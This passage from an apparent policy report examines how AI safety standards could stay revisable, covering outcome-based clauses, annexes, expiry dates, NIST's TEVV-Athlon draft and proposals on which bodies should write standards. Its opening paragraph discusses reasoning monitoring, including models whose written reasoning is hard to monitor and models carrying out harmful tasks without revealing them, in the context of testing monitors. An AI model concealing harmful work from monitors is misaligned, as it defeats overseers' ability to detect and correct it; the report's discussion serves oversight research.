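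Reasoning monitoring is the least ready, because GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. NIST did not list the practice in 2024, but it placed the nearest topic, explainability, in the bottom tier because researchers had not established how useful the techniques are for particular purposes. To test monitoring, researchers could plant known misbehaviour in models from several developers and count how much a monitor catches. Good results across two generations of models would justify guidance on how to use monitoring as a safeguard. If models learned to do complex harmful tasks without revealing them in their written reasoning, committees should drop the idea.

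### Designs that keep a standard revisable

A committee can also reduce the harm from being wrong by writing a standard that requires an outcome and leaves the means open. NIST's 2024 plan favours this approach because companies of different sizes can comply in different ways. For instance, a standard might require that a test agent be unable to reach outside systems, but not specify the software that contains it. Developers could then adopt better software without waiting for the standard to be revised.

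An outcome requirement needs a way to measure the outcome. Without one, committees tend to use words such as "appropriate", which are hard to audit. For example, a developer might run one benchmark once and explain why it chose that benchmark. One auditor might accept this as appropriate testing because the developer justified its choice, while another might reject it because repeated runs would have cost little. Both readings are consistent with the standard, so certification depends on which auditor the developer hires.

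Flexible wording also appeals to the companies that have to comply. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's decision to plan a testing framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV [testing, evaluation, verification and validation] methods". The decision has good technical grounds, but it also makes TechNet's members less likely to fail an audit. A committee can limit the problem by specifying what developers must record, such as the methods they considered and why they rejected them. Auditors could then compare the records, although a developer could still write a convincing justification for a poor test.

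Another design keeps lasting duties in the main clauses and puts details that change often in annexes. A clause might require evaluators to use a current list of attacks, with the list itself in an annex. This works only if someone can update the annex quickly. Changing an annex that contains requirements normally takes a vote, as with the rest of the standard, and companies can ignore an annex that contains only advice. A maintenance agency can make updates faster, but most of the standard's practical effect may then come from text that national bodies never voted on. If a law cites a dated edition, it can also hold companies to the old annex after an update.

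Expiry dates force a committee to make a decision it might otherwise postpone. ISO's PAS documents have a six-year limit, which is a long time in AI. With a shorter limit, however, a useful safeguard could lapse because the committee was busy, leaving companies and regulators with no agreed practice. Members may also renew a document just to avoid that gap. Requiring each renewal to cite new test results would help, provided that someone has paid for the tests.

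Incidents can also trigger a review. According to Collman and colleagues, petroleum companies investigate accidents and near misses to document risks they hadn't expected, then either plan how to reduce each risk or have a manager explicitly accept it. An AI standard could similarly require a committee to meet within, say, 60 days of a serious incident. But such a review happens only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for the worst accidents. It also depends on companies reporting incidents that might lead to stricter rules for them, and a committee that has just studied one accident may write rules that fit only that accident.

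The designs can support each other. For automated capability tests, the main clauses could require task audits and an annex could list acceptable benchmarks. Each listing would expire after a year, or sooner if an audit found faults in more than 10 per cent of tasks. After OpenAI's audits, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro would both have come off the list. But they would have stayed on it until someone did those audits, which took engineers many hours.

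### TEVV-Athlon

NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft goes further than flexible wording by setting out how to design a test instead of providing one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". Comments closed on 6 October 2026. The draft is guidance, but a committee could standardise the same approach.

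Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. A hypothetical hospital that wants AI to draft discharge letters might go through them as follows:

| Stage | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | State that letters must be accurate and must not reveal another patient's details |
| Define and construct | Decide what counts as a serious error, then plan a trial with doctors and a test for leaked data |
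| Apply and measure | Run both and record the results |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide whether the evidence supports using the system on every ward or only on those in the trial |

NIST would call the trial and the leak test "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the hospital wants to measure. The draft is meant to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an agent, so its steps could stay the same while the tests change. This gives it a better chance of lasting than a standard that names a benchmark.

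The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people treat it as a target. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, reports that NIST recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real use. He expects pressure to turn even this framework into a checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want a simple result. In his experience, organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk.

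Marks considers the flexibility a strength that compliance departments should leave alone. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing software for its own wards, but less convincing for a regulator who has to compare two developers, because each could follow all four stages and produce results that aren't comparable. The organisation also sets its own objectives, so a developer that never lists harm to outsiders as an objective could complete the process without testing for it. A safety standard based on this approach would need some compulsory objectives, and the committee would again have to agree on what to measure for them.

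### Who should write which part

Fort proposes that AI safety institutes take a larger part in international standards, and compares three groups of countries in which they could do so.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, such as the US, the UK, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
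| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans |
| All members of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

The groups could work in parallel, and the first group could later submit its standards to ISO and IEC. The ratings are Fort's own judgements. The interpretability example is odd because it gives one of NIST's least mature topics to the group with the least technical expertise. The word may be a slip for "interoperability", which the brief discusses in the same context.

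Roberts and Ziosi would instead divide the work by subject. Traditional standards bodies would handle what they call "trailing-edge" issues, which are well established and suit general rules about process and management. Newer organisations, including safety institutes and industry consortia such as MLCommons, would write detailed specifications on "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the latest models. They would act as regulatory intermediaries, which turn general rules into something a company can apply.

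Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was to let new organisations replace the old ones, as the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet standards. But companies adopt internet standards out of self-interest, as they do railway gauges, and this isn't true of safety rules. The other was for standards bodies to rely more on PAS documents and technical specifications. Roberts and Ziosi expect these to remain slower than the work of institutes and consortia, and worry that faster procedures would weaken scrutiny and help large companies control the text.

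That objection applies to the technical specifications recommended above for incident reports and capability tests. It is weaker when a specification covers only things that change slowly, such as which fields a report contains or how to audit a benchmark. Institutes could then maintain the benchmark lists and model settings, as Roberts and Ziosi propose. Their evidence comes from interviews about bias in language models, and they do not claim that it applies to every safety topic.

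The two proposals overlap in practice. The Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests is the kind of detailed document that Roberts and Ziosi want from intermediaries, and it resembles the work of Fort's first group, though it is not a standard. The intermediaries lack a firm link to the formal committees. MLCommons has a liaison with the ISO and IEC subcommittee, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the safety institutes' relationships with standards bodies appeared weak.

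Neither arrangement is well suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept. Fort would have a small group of allied governments set safety thresholds, but that group has the lowest legitimacy of those compared. Standards bodies have broader membership, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that these bodies could settle questions of value. One cited a US rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring, which would be illegal to build into a system in the UK. Legislators or regulators could set the acceptable level of risk, leaving institutes to work out how to measure it and committees to standardise the methods that prove reliable.

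Relying on institutes also has a practical weakness because governments can change the institutes' mandates or budgets, and drafts such as NIST's AI 800-1 can stall. A standard that refers to an institute's list of tests should therefore name a second organisation that can take over the list, and state what evaluators should use if neither organisation keeps it up to date.
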